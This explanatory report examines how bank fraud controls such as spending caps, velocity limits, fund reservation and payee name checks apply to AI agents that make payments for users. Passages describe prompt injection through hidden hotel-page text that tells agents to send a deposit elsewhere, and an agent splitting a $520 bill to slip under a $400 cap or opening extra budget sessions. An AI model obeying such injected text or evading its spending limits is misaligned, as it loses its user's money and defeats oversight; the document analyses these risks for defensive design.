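# Which payment fraud controls carry over to constraining autonomous AI agents

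## What do payment fraud controls assume about the payer?

Payment fraud controls are the rules and checks that banks, card networks and payment firms use to try to stop money from wrongly leaving an account, and to limit the loss when it does. Examples include a daily spending limit, a text message asking the customer to confirm a purchase, and a one-day wait before a large transfer to a new recipient. Most of these controls were designed for a person with a card or a phone, who decides to pay and whom the bank can call if something looks odd.

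An AI agent here means an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, including payments, for a user without approval of each step. The user is the person or organisation whose money the agent spends. For example, a user might ask an agent to keep the office printer in ink and see nothing more until the receipts arrive. Whether payment fraud controls still limit the damage when such an agent goes wrong depends on what each control assumes about the payer.

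### Two payments, from instruction to settlement

When a customer buys a $60 pair of shoes online with a card, several firms handle the payment. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, the acquirer passes card takings on to the shop's bank account, and the payment gateway links the shop's website to the card system (Lloyds Bank, *How online payments work*, 2025).

When the customer presses "pay", a request travels through the gateway, the acquirer and the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account, the card's status and its own risk rules, then approves or declines the payment. This is the main point at which anyone can refuse it. As Silicon Canals explains, the instant part of a card purchase is only an approval message. The issuer has placed a hold on the amount so that the customer cannot spend it twice, but no money has reached the shop yet.

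The shop then "captures" the payment by confirming that it wants the money. It can do this at once or wait until it ships the goods, according to *How cards work*, documentation from the payment processor Hello Clever. A shop that has doubts before capture can cancel the payment and release the hold. After capture, the banks exchange the payment details, which is called clearing, and then the funds move, which is called settlement. The card networks arrange both on each processing day (Philadelphia Fed, 2013), and settlement happens one to three business days after capture, according to Hello Clever. The customer can still dispute the purchase after settlement, and the issuer can order a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop's side.

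Suppose the same customer sends the $60 from a banking app by instant transfer. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand lists much the same stages for any electronic payment: the payer instructs the bank, the bank checks that the funds are there, it sets up the transaction with the payee's bank, and the money goes out. An instant transfer completes these stages in seconds. The payer's bank can refuse or delay the payment before sending it. Afterwards, it can usually do little more than ask the receiving bank to return the money, and if the payee has already moved it, there is nothing left to return.

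Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), a trade commentary, describes how scammers exploited the speed and irreversibility of Zelle, a US instant-payment service, and left banks, regulators and customers arguing for years over who was responsible.

### Unauthorised fraud and APP fraud

Those arguments depended on the distinction between unauthorised and authorised fraud. In unauthorised fraud, someone with no right to use the account or card, such as a thief with a copied card number, makes the payment. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives the account holder into sending the money. The most common form in Britain is the purchase scam, in which the victim pays for goods that do not exist or never arrive. Purchase scams made up 71% of APP cases in 2024, and 85% of them began online, according to figures from the banking trade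 body UK Finance cited in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation*.

Passwords, fingerprints and one-time codes work against unauthorised fraud but not against authorised push payment (APP) fraud, such as a purchase scam, because the real customer is making the payment and will pass every check. To counter APP fraud, a bank has to influence the customer's decision by warning them, asking questions or making them wait. Consumer law often treats the two kinds of fraud differently. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, has written that scams over person-to-person payments already exposed gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and that payments by AI agents may expose more.

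### How agents pay

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card. In practice the agent gets a token, a substitute card number that can carry its own spending limit. Robinhood, a US brokerage, began letting customers' agents spend on a virtual card in beta in late May 2026. That date comes from *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*, a blog post by Callsign, which sells fraud checks to banks. Token payments go through the card system, so the issuer's refusal, the hold and the chargeback still apply.

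A mandate adds a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy or pay, often with a maximum amount. It carries a cryptographic signature so that others can check who approved it and that nobody has altered it since. The Agent Payments Protocol is one scheme that uses mandates. A mandate does not move money, so the agent still needs a payment method such as a card or bank transfer.

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes the completed first phase of a pilot between Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed a euro balance in Frankfurt and could request currency trades. A Kinexys agent checked each request against a signed mandate, then executed the trade, passed the request to a person or refused it.

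The third method is for machines buying from machines. x402, started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is named after a status code in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent payments, describes how it works. An agent requests something from a server, such as a data feed. The server responds with code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent pays, typically in a stablecoin (a digital token whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request. Buyer and seller don't need accounts with each other, and no person has to approve anything. A related system from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo also lets an agent open a funded session and spend from it gradually, which suits thousands of very small charges. Neither system has an issuer that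 can place a hold or order a chargeback.

### How far deployment has got

By the end of 2026, the infrastructure for agent payments was well ahead of agents' actual spending. All four global card schemes had launched frameworks for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Mastercard's Agent Pay was processing pilot transactions in several countries by the summer, and the Chrome browser supported agent payments, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. Coinbase connected agents to customers' funded accounts in June. Visa was running a live pilot with the invoicing firms BILL and Billtrust in which agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved.

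There is little data on actual use. The British retailer John Lewis said that searches from AI agents had reached 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year before, but this figure doesn't measure purchases. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on one cryptocurrency platform.

Much of what exists also gives the agent little freedom. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person takes every action. At the second, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At the upper two, agents act on their own within a policy or towards a broad goal. The Visa and Kinexys pilots appear to be at the second level, and Daly judged them far from letting an agent pick a supplier, negotiate and pay. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects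 more independent agents to suit businesses, since company purchases tend to recur and already have approved suppliers and budgets. *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reported this view from his speech at a banking conference in September.

### What the banks said in 2026

In June, two industry leaders at a digital banking conference warned that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026). The same month, payments consultant Jagdeep Sahota told a panel that he would hold back from letting a model decide on its own to move money (Nacha, *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models*, 2026).

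On September 22, a group of banks including NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published principles for shopping by AI agents. They said their customers were keen on it but feared an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. They also said the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) lists the remedies the group plans to raise with policymakers, including a duty to disclose that an agent is involved in a transaction.

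The banks have a commercial interest in where agent payments run, and one risk they named was that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections, which may well mean methods other than cards. But Waller, who has no such stake, made a similar point in his speech, saying that fraud detection may need recalibrating because its design largely reflects human behaviour, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). In October, US banks found unvetted agents already accessing customers' accounts, as Hale reported in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026).

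### How an agent loses money

"Agent fraud" is too loose a term to test a control against, because the money can go in quite different ways.

The simplest case is a stolen credential. An attacker copies the agent's card token, or the key to its digital wallet, and spends the money without involving the agent. This is ordinary unauthorised fraud, though agents create new places to steal credentials from. The September group worried about agents that ask customers for their card details and type them directly into websites.

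An attacker can also target what the agent reads instead of the credential. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in that material to change what the agent does. This works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably distinguish which words carry the user's authority. For example, a hotel's page might include an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI agent to send a "deposit" to another account. Mao and colleagues describe 12 ways a compromise in an agent's reasoning or tools can spread to its funds, and mark three as more speculative for lack of direct evidence.

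Criminals can deceive an agent without hidden commands. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reported in August 2026 that a scam-detection service had found fake copies of established British retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results. An agent that trusted those results would have paid a criminal while following its instructions. This resembles APP fraud, except that the agent, rather than the account holder, is deceived and makes the payment.

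Agents can make honest mistakes too. João Moura, who runs the anti-fraud vendor Fraudio, gives the example in Electronic Payments International of an agent told to find a flight for less than €500. It may obey and still book an awful route or add services nobody wanted. A genuine business can also overcharge, selling real goods at a price a careful buyer would have refused. Retailers are already competing to influence what chatbots recommend, so sellers have good reason to find out what an agent will accept.

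In the last case, the agent knowingly exceeds a limit in its instructions to get the task done, with no outsider or error involved. For example, an agent with a $400 limit on each payment might split a $520 bill in two. "Knowingly" here means only that the limit was in the agent's instructions and that the agent's reasoning or actions took account of it. Like a dishonest employee with a company card, the agent has valid credentials, and if the limit exists only in its instructions, nothing but the agent's own compliance enforces it.

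### Five assumptions, and a $400 hotel

Controls on human payers rest on one or more of five assumptions:

1. The payer is slow. Setting up a payment takes a person a minute or so, and losses build at a pace somebody can notice.
2. The payer has stable habits, so a strange payment stands out.
3. The payer can be questioned, and the answers tell the bank something.
4. The payer can reconsider. Given an hour or a night, some victims see through the story.
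5. The payer can get the money back, so a missed fraud is not always a final loss.

None of these five assumptions was ever fully true of people. For example, fraudsters coach their victims on what to tell the bank. Testing a control means asking which of the assumptions it needs, and whether an agent's speed or an attacker who changes tactics makes those assumptions false. A control carries over if it still limits harm when the payer is an agent, either unchanged or with a specific change. That change will often concern the enforcement point, the place outside the AI model where another system checks a payment before it goes through.

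Take a user who tells an agent to book one night in Lisbon for up to $400, and goes to bed.

An agent tries a booking site, gets no confirmation, and tries a second and a third. All three bookings go through. The agent has spent $1,200 in under a minute, and each payment was within the per-payment limit. A person would probably have stopped after the first attempt to check their email.

An agent's booking may look suspicious to the user's bank even when it is correct. The user normally pays for groceries and petrol from a phone in Ohio, but this payment arrives at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using a website. Lev Brodsky of the payment firm FinteqHub gave Daly nearly the same example of a purchase that looks suspicious but is routine for an agent. The bank may also miss a hijacked agent, because it pays from the same server and at similar hours as one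 working properly. Checks based on spending habits may still work for some agents, since one that books the same hotel for the same sales team every month may be more regular than any person.

Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel through a forged website, and the bank stops the payment to ask about it. If the bank asks the agent, the agent will confirm the payment, because its answer is based on the forged page. If the bank asks the user, they can truthfully say they wanted a hotel in Lisbon for about $400, but they have never seen the website, whereas a person who booked a fake hotel themselves would at least have looked at it.

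Waiting may not help either. A person who has paid a deposit to a stranger might mention it to someone during the delay and realize that it sounds suspicious. An agent that runs again on the same text after the delay will most likely reach the same conclusion, unless the user steps in or the agent gets new information.

Whether the user can get the $400 back depends largely on the payment method, which the agent may have chosen by itself. If it paid a fake hotel by card, the user can dispute the charge. If it accepted the site's discount for paying by instant transfer or stablecoin, the money is probably gone. If the hotel is real but the booking is non-refundable and for the wrong date, even a card dispute may not help, because the user authorised the agent and the hotel held the room.

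## Do spending caps and velocity limits hold against software?

The agent that booked three hotels in Lisbon spent $1,200 under a $400 limit because the limit applied to each payment separately. A $400 limit on the whole task would have stopped the second booking. Banks often put both kinds of limit on the same customer. The choice between them rarely matters much for a person making a few payments a day, but it matters a great deal when software is paying.

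### Caps, counts and windows

A per-payment cap is the simplest limit to run, because the bank only has to compare each payment's amount with the cap. A velocity limit restricts what an account can do over a period, so the bank also needs a record of earlier payments. It can limit the number of payments, such as ten an hour, or their total value, such as a daily spending cap of $500.

Of these, only the value limit bounds the total loss by itself. An agent with a per-payment cap of $50 can make any number of $50 payments, and an agent limited to ten payments an hour can make one of $50,000. Together, the cap and the count limit bound the total at $500 an hour.

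The window can be fixed or sliding. In a fixed window, the running total resets at a set time, such as midnight, so an agent can spend up to twice the cap around a reset. With a cap of $500 a day, it could spend $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 at 12:01 a.m., for a total of $1,000 in two minutes, without exceeding the cap on either date. The total is a little lower if the payments don't divide evenly into the cap. With $60 payments, the agent can spend $480 on each side of midnight, or $960 in all.

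A sliding window has no reset. Each time the agent tries to pay, the bank adds up everything the agent spent in the previous 24 hours. At 12:01 a.m. that sum still includes the $500 from two minutes earlier, so the bank refuses the payment. The bank has to store the time and amount of each recent payment instead of one total. It can store less by keeping a subtotal for each hour and adding up the latest 24. An agent could then spend twice the limit within a day, but only by waiting about 23 hours between the two bursts.

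Neither kind of window does much to stop steady losses small enough to stay under the limit. At $500 a day, losses can reach $15,000 in 30 days if nobody reviews the account.

### Five seconds or ten minutes

Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent and makes it send five $20 payments a second. If the bank's fraud team takes ten minutes to notice and shut it down, the loss is $60,000. With a $500 daily cap, the agent reaches the cap after 25 payments, or five seconds, and can spend nothing more that day.

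The table compares this agent with a thief who makes one $20 payment a minute by hand. It assumes that no window resets during the ten minutes.

| Limit in force | Loss in ten minutes, one payment a minute | Loss in ten minutes, five payments a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $60,000 |
| $50 per payment | $200 | $60,000 |
| 30 payments an hour | $200 | $600 |
| $500 a day | $200 | $500 |

None of the limits reduces the loss from the thief, so the bank may never find out which of them it was relying on. The per-payment cap doesn't help against the agent either, but the other two limits do. Without a limit on the total, the loss is the size of each payment times the payment rate times the fraud team's delay, so a payer 300 times as fast loses 300 times as much. With a daily cap, speed only determines how soon the agent reaches the cap, and each further day of delay costs the user another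 $500. Without the cap, each further minute would cost $6,000.

The velocity limits discussed so far act as a ceiling, which works whatever the payer is. Banks also use velocity as a warning sign. Twenty purchases in a minute suggest a thief using a script, because cardholders don't shop that fast. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* argues that an authorised agent can legitimately make hundreds of payments in seconds, which "kills velocity as a signal". FICO, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, gives no test results to support this.

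Velocity limits set for human shoppers don't work for some agents. An agent that buys data over x402 might pay a cent for each of a hundred requests a minute, all day. It would set off the alarm constantly, and the bank would have to switch the alarm off or raise the limit until it caught nothing. But an agent that books four hotel rooms a month has no more reason than a person to make twenty bookings in a minute. For an agent with a narrow job, speed can still be a useful warning if somebody sets the threshold to suit the job.

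Even then, an attacker can steal at the agent's normal pace. Suppose the data-buying agent keeps making a hundred payments a minute, but each is now $20. The count is still normal, but spending has risen from $1 a minute to $2,000. A value limit would stop this almost at once. Value limits generally suit agents better than count limits, because an agent's legitimate work may involve very many payments but seldom a large amount of money.

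### One budget, several spenders

A $500 daily cap limits a company's losses to $500 a day only if all its agents share that cap. A company that runs ten purchasing agents, each with its own $500 daily cap, can lose $5,000 a day, and can lose it in five seconds if all ten read a supplier page containing malicious instructions.

Limits for people have the same gap. A resolution from Brazil's central bank limits night-time payments on Pix, the country's instant payment system, to R$1,000 for each deposit or prepaid account, so a customer with three accounts has three limits. This gap is modest for people because opening accounts takes time and few people have many, whereas a developer can start another agent in seconds.

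The remedy is a single budget that every agent and every payment method draws on. Limits that apply only to a single transaction can't enforce one because they keep no record of earlier payments. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from policies that do keep a record, such as rate limits and cumulative spending bounds. On a blockchain, a programmable wallet can apply record-keeping policies each time an agent requests a payment, but it tracks only its own payments. If an agent has a card, a bank account and a stablecoin wallet, each provider sees only its own total, and only a system that sits in front of all three can add them up.

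A shared total can fail when several agents check it at the same moment. Suppose a company has $500 left in its daily budget and its agents send 100 requests of $20 at once, each handled by a separate server process. Every process reads the $500 balance, approves its payment and records $20 spent. The company has now spent $2,000, but because each process overwrote the last one's entry, the record may show $480 still available.

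A person with one phone rarely triggers this, but an agent that splits its work into parallel tasks could trigger it by accident, and an attacker could do so on purpose.

Reserving money before each payment prevents simultaneous requests from overspending the same balance. The system checks the balance and subtracts the payment in one indivisible step before any money moves, so it checks the next request against what remains. Once the balance is used up, further requests fail. If a payment fails after the money is reserved, the system returns the amount to the balance. A card issuer does something similar when it approves a purchase and places a hold on the amount.

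A spending cap is difficult to apply when nobody knows whether a payment went through. In Lisbon, the first booking site sent no confirmation, although the booking had succeeded. If the system had returned the $400 to the budget when no confirmation arrived, the agent could have booked again. If it had kept the $400 reserved until the site or the bank confirmed the outcome, the second booking would have failed, and the user would have had only one hotel room. But reserving the money also ties up the budget when a payment really did fail, until somebody checks.

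A company can also avoid the shared counter by dividing the budget in advance, giving each of ten agents $50 of the $500. Total spending then stays within $500 even if the agents never communicate. But one agent may run out while another has money it doesn't need.

### Limits on agents and customers today

AgentCore payments, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets developers' agents pay from a user's digital wallet. *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes the service's safeguards while it was in preview. Each payment takes place within a "session" with a budget and an expiry time. The service checks each request against the budget before signing the payment, and refuses any request that would exceed it. If signing fails after the service has deducted the money, the service restores it. This is reservation, at least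 in outline, but AWS does not explain there how the service handles simultaneous requests.

AWS says prompt injection can't lift the spending cap because the check runs outside the model. That follows from the design, provided the agent has no other route to the money. An external check is better than a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, but an injected instruction can still determine where the agent sends all the money the cap allows.

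The examples in AWS's developer guide page *Create a payment session* set a budget of $100 and an expiry of 60 or 120 minutes. The service refuses further payments once the session reaches either limit. At the rate in the earlier example, an agent would spend $100 in one second. According to AWS's *SessionLimits* reference, a session has one spending limit, which caps the total. Developers cannot use this setting to cap each payment or the amount spent per minute, so an agent can spend the $100 on one purchase or on ten thousand one-cent data requests.

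Each new session comes with a new budget, so an agent with ten $100 sessions can spend $1,000. AWS guards against this by separating credentials so that no role that can configure sessions or raise budgets can also make payments. The separation only works if the developer keeps the session-opening credentials away from the agent. If the developer's software opens a session whenever the agent asks, the agent can spend more than $100 by asking for more sessions.

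The wallet limits total losses more firmly. The user tops it up on the wallet provider's site, which the agent cannot reach. If the wallet holds $200, the agent can lose at most $200, however many sessions it runs. This is the same protection that a prepaid card gives a teenager, and it disappears if the user keeps $5,000 in the wallet for convenience.

Other limits on delegated spending apply to each payment separately. In India, an e-mandate lets a merchant collect recurring payments that the customer approved in advance. The 2026 rules allow up to ₹15,000 a payment without a further check, and more in some categories, according to Multibagg's *RBI e-Mandate 2026*. This threshold doesn't limit how many mandates a customer, or an agent acting for one, sets up.

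The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed a fuller set of limits in November 2026. Its draft rules would let customers cap the amount they send per payment, per recipient per day, per channel (such as mobile or internet banking) per day and across all digital channels, as Yadav reported in *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts*. A customer who set a daily limit of ₹20,000 for one recipient could send that person no more that day, even if the bank's standard limit was higher. Customers could also switch a channel off for certain hours. The RBI is taking comments until December 14 and proposes to start the new limits on July 1, 2027, according to MK in *RBI draft*.

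The RBI wrote the draft for human customers, but the limit across all channels is the one an agent's user would most want. A per-recipient limit does little against an agent that pays three hotels, or an attacker with thirty accounts. The overall limit covers all of these payments, although presumably each bank would count only payments from its own accounts, so a customer of two banks would have two totals. An agent that uses its user's ordinary login would also share the limit with the user, and might use up the day's allowance before the user needs it.

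### What limits have done for human payers

Brazil offers the closest thing to a population-wide test of a hard limit. After Pix launched in November 2020, criminals began briefly kidnapping people and forcing them to send money from their phones. In 2021 police reported that these "lightning kidnappings" had risen nearly 40%, according to PYMNTS's *Brazil Limits Pix Payments Amid Kidnapping Spree*. The central bank responded by limiting transfers between individuals to R$1,000 (about $200 at the time) between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. Customers could raise the limit only after a wait, so a kidnapper couldn't force a victim to raise it immediately.

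Kidnappings in São Paulo state did not fall at first. There were 165 between January and September 2022, compared with 160 in all of 2021, according to a newspaper survey cited in The Rio Times' *Kidnappings in São Paulo state reach the highest level in 15 years*. More than 90% of investigations involved ambushes arranged through dating apps. Police recorded 58 kidnappings of that type in the first half of 2022, 25 in the first half of 2023 and two in the first half of 2024. ABCD Jornal's *Registros do ‘golpe do amor’ passaram de 58 casos, em 2022* attributes the drop to the investigators who broke up the gangs.

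The night limit applied during both the rise and the fall, so it can't explain either on its own. These counts are also a poor measure of a cap because they don't include how much each victim lost, which is what a cap directly limits. The night limit could even give a kidnapper a reason to hold the victim until it ends at 6 a.m.

Figures from Vietnam, which uses a softer limit, are more encouraging. Since July 2024, customers there have needed a biometric check, such as a face scan, to send more than 10 million dong (about $400) at once or more than 20 million dong in a day. VietNamNet reported from a central bank press conference that by late September the number of fraud-related accounts had fallen by 72% and reported transfer frauds had halved to about 700. In 2025, Vietnam News Agency reported that fraud and theft cases involving individuals had fallen by 59% compared with the period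 before the rule.

There was no comparison group, and the threshold was only part of the change. Over the same period, the banks checked more than 120 million customer records against official identity data, which would have removed many accounts that criminals had opened under false names. A person who passes the face scan can still send as much as before, so the results are evidence for checks triggered by an amount, but provide little evidence about spending caps. An agent would need its user to complete the scan.

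The rule seems to have inconvenienced honest customers little. Two months after it began, Vietnam's banks were handling a little over 25 million transactions a day, almost the same as before, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam mandatory biometric authentication leads to big drop in bank account fraud*. One would expect this, because about 90% of online transfers were below the threshold of 10 million dong, as Haiquan Online's *Transferring 10 million VND may require biometric authentication* reported when officials were still planning the rule.

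In September 2025, after cyberattacks on smaller financial technology firms, Brazil's central bank also capped transfers at R$15,000 each for firms it had not yet authorised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025). It applied the same cap to institutions that connect to the financial network through an outside technology provider. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) states that the central settlement system automatically rejects anything larger, so an attacker who controls a small firm's computers can't send R$1 million in one transfer. An agent's cap likewise needs to be enforced by a system that keeps working if the agent is hijacked. The central bank describes the rule but gives no fraud figures from before and after it. Because the cap applies to each transfer, an attacker can still send many transfers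 of R$15,000.

Brazil had already dropped per-payment limits for ordinary Pix customers. Under the old rules, someone with limits of R$1,000 per payment and R$3,000 per day had to make three payments to send R$3,000, as the journalist Nunes explained. The new rules kept the daily limit but let the customer send the full amount at once. In this example, the per-payment limit had forced an honest customer to make two extra payments and a thief to make about as many. An agent would need less than a second to make them.

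### How large should the cap be?

Suppose an agent places about ten orders a month for office supplies, at up to $40 each. A monthly cap of $400 covers these orders and needs no further attention, but an attacker who hijacks the agent on the first of the month can spend the whole $400. A cap of $40 per order exposes a tenth as much at any moment.

The smaller cap, on each order, works only if the agent can't open new orders itself. Otherwise the agent can renew its own budget, just as it could by opening AWS sessions. The cap holds if the office's stock system opens each order when a shelf runs low. Using both caps is sensible because the order cap limits a single mistake and the monthly cap limits the damage if orders are opened wrongly. Capping the total for each order also defeats the simplest evasion, splitting one large bill into several small payments.

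A cap set exactly at the expected price will block legitimate purchases. A $400 hotel in Lisbon may add a city tax, or the exchange rate may move overnight, leaving the user without a room. The right margin above the expected price depends on how harmful a wrong refusal is compared with a missed fraud.

By a rough estimate, a limit on Pix payments is worth having if it blocks no more than about 20 honest payments for each fraud it stops. This estimate uses data and assumptions from *PixSim*, a simulator of fraud on Pix (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026). Among cases that banks accepted as fraud, the average payment was R$1,975, compared with R$414 for Pix payments in general. In 2025 victims got back only 9% of the money in accepted cases, mostly because the accounts that received it were already empty or nearly so. Stopping one average fraud therefore saves about R$1,800. The simulator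 assumes that wrongly blocking a payment does harm worth R$50 plus 2% of the amount, or R$89.50 for a payment the size of the average fraud.

That standard is hard to meet with a limit that applies to every customer. Accepted fraud makes up only about one in 18,000 Pix payments, so the payments a cap blocks have to be hundreds of times more likely than average to be fraudulent. The true fraud rate must be higher, since many victims never report, and the R$50 is the researchers' assumption. Still, the calculation helps explain why banks set general limits well above what most customers spend.

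A user can cap an agent's spending much more tightly than a bank can cap a customer's, because the user knows what the agent is for. A bank has to leave room for a customer who might buy a car tomorrow, but an agent that buys office supplies will never need to, so refusing it a R$2,000 payment does no harm. This advantage shrinks as the agent's job becomes more general, and a personal assistant that might buy anything needs a cap nearly as high as its user's.

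The cap also has to count money that the agent has promised but not yet paid. An agent with a $20 budget could sign up for a $15 trial that renews at $90 a month. The session would expire long before the first full charge, but the subscription would continue. The cap could count the full commitment at sign-up, or the user could forbid the agent to agree to recurring charges.

When there is no history, the usual approach is to start with a low limit. AWS recommends starting an agent on a small budget and increasing it as the agent proves reliable. The RBI draft would have banks set a limit for the first 24 hours after a customer activates a digital channel. Since November 2024, Brazil has limited Pix payments from a phone or computer that the customer hasn't registered to R$200 each and R$1,000 a day. A bank could reasonably treat a new agent the same way. Limits this low get in the way of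 some ordinary payments. In 2025, 21% of Pix payments between individuals were for R$200 or more, though only 8% of payments from individuals to businesses were. Raising the limit after an agent has behaved well also raises the amount that someone who later hijacks it could spend.

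## Can checking the payee contain an agent?

A hijacked agent can still send an attacker everything its spending cap allows. Checking who will receive the money can stop even that.

Two common controls check the payee. A name-matching service tells the payer whether an account belongs to the person or business they mean to pay, but the payer decides whether to go ahead. With an allowlist, the payment system blocks payments to any payee not on the list, even if the payer wants to make them.

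### What a name check compares

Confirmation of Payee is Britain's name-matching service. A customer who adds a new payee enters a name, a sort code (the number that identifies the bank or branch) and an account number. The customer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account, and shows the customer the answer before any money moves. A regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the service, and they had largely done so by July 2020. More than 320 organisations now offer it and together run over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

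The EU's equivalent, Verification of Payee, has been compulsory for euro-area banks since October 9, 2025. The payee's bank gives one of four answers: match, close match, no match or verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name registered to the account (Banco de España, *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, 2025). A close match might differ only in punctuation, word order or a company suffix such as "GmbH" (PKO Bank Polski, *Safer euro payments*, 2026). The payer can still make the payment after a no match.

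A match shows only that the name and the account number belong together. The account holder may still be dishonest, the goods may not exist, and the payer may owe nothing. PayTechLaw's *Verification of Payee (VoP) under the Instant Payment Regulation (EU)* points out that the account may also be frozen, so a match doesn't show that the payee can legally receive the money.

Criminals have found ways to get around payee checks. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), British banks reported that fraudsters were directing victims' payments to "mule" accounts, which other people let criminals use, and giving the account holder's real name so that the check succeeded. The paper also describes a simpler method, which is to warn the victim in advance that the account is too new to produce a match. In France, fraudsters have told companies that the check works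 better for individuals and asked them to name a supplier's finance chief as the payee, according to an anti-fraud coordinator quoted by Cazenave and Hollette in *Verification of Payee*.

A no match is weak evidence of fraud because no matches are far more common than fraud. Cazenave and Hollette, who work at the French bank Natixis, report that in the December and January after the launch, 66% of checks produced a match, 13% a near match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector* reports a similar share of no matches, 14%, in Luxembourg's first results. In Italy, Ardizzi, Figoli and colleagues (2026) found in the Bank of Italy's *Rapporto sulle operazioni di pagamento fraudolente in Italia* that about 12 in every 100,000 instant transfers were fraudulent in the second half of 2025. If French rates are similar,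 only about one no match in 1,600 would be a fraud, even if every fraud produced a no match.

Most of the other mismatches have ordinary causes. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* warns that customers may know a business by its brand and not its registered name. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* notes that some payment systems cut long names short and that large companies use several names.

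### What name checks have achieved

Payee checks have had their best results with honest mistakes, such as a mistyped account number. In the first full year of checks at Britain's six largest banking groups, the value of misdirected payments fell by 35%, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022). There was no comparison group, but misdirected payments began to fall in early 2020, when the first of these banks introduced the checks, and fell further as others followed.

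The effect on fraud is harder to measure. The Payment Systems Regulator considered only the kinds of scam that a name check might stop, such as fake invoices and criminals posing as bank staff. These made up about half of APP fraud by value in 2021. It then estimated how much these scams had fallen at firms with the check, relative to firms without it, from the third quarter of 2020.

| Change up to | By value | By number of scams |
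|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

Even the better quarters probably overstate the benefit. Some scammers moved to accounts at firms that had not introduced the check. Each scam that moved lowered the figure for firms with the check and raised it for firms without it, so the gap between the two groups widened by more than total fraud fell. By 2022, firms without the check handled less than 5% of the value of Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfers, but received 15–20% of the value of these scams.

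The regulator doesn't explain why the effect had vanished by mid-2022. Several payment firms told it that fraudsters were now coaching victims past the warning. Coverage has since become almost complete, which should leave scammers fewer places to go, but a newer British estimate is hard to find. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) covered the rules on reimbursing victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures, but not name checking.

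Italy's figures are more encouraging, but they don't show how much the check helped. The fraud rate on instant transfers, measured by value, was 38% lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first half, and 53% lower than in the second half of 2024. Together, these figures imply that the rate had already fallen by about a quarter before the check became compulsory, which it was for less than half of the second half of 2025. Ordinary transfers got the same check, and their much lower fraud rate barely moved. Ardizzi and colleagues say only that banks' new precautions, including name checks and customer warnings, presumably helped.

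O'Shea (2024) reports a more dramatic figure for the Netherlands in *The simple banking process that could stamp out scams*, crediting name checking with an 81% fall in fraudulent domestic transfers, but gives no source for the number.

### When an agent gets the warning

A name check was designed to make a person stop and think. Finance Finland advises anyone who gets an unexplained mismatch to contact the payee. An agent on a forged website might follow this advice by asking the site's own chat assistant, which would reassure it.

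The source of the payee's name also matters. The check is most useful when a criminal keeps a name the payer knows but replaces the account number, as in the case Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026) describes. It would help an agent paying a regular supplier's doctored invoice as much as it would help a person, provided the agent took the supplier's name from the company's own records.

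The agent looking for a hotel in Lisbon has no such records. It takes both the name and the account number from the hotel's website. If a forger has opened an account for a company called Lisboa Stay and puts that name on the payment page, the bank will report a match. A person could make the same mistake, but might notice that the hotel had a different name on the previous page.

The bank could make the check stricter by refusing any agent's payment when the payee's name doesn't match. At the French rates, that would block about a fifth of transfers, nearly all of them legitimate. An agent with a dozen regular suppliers could avoid most of these refusals if somebody entered each supplier's registered name correctly once. An agent that buys from whichever supplier is cheapest would keep having payments refused.

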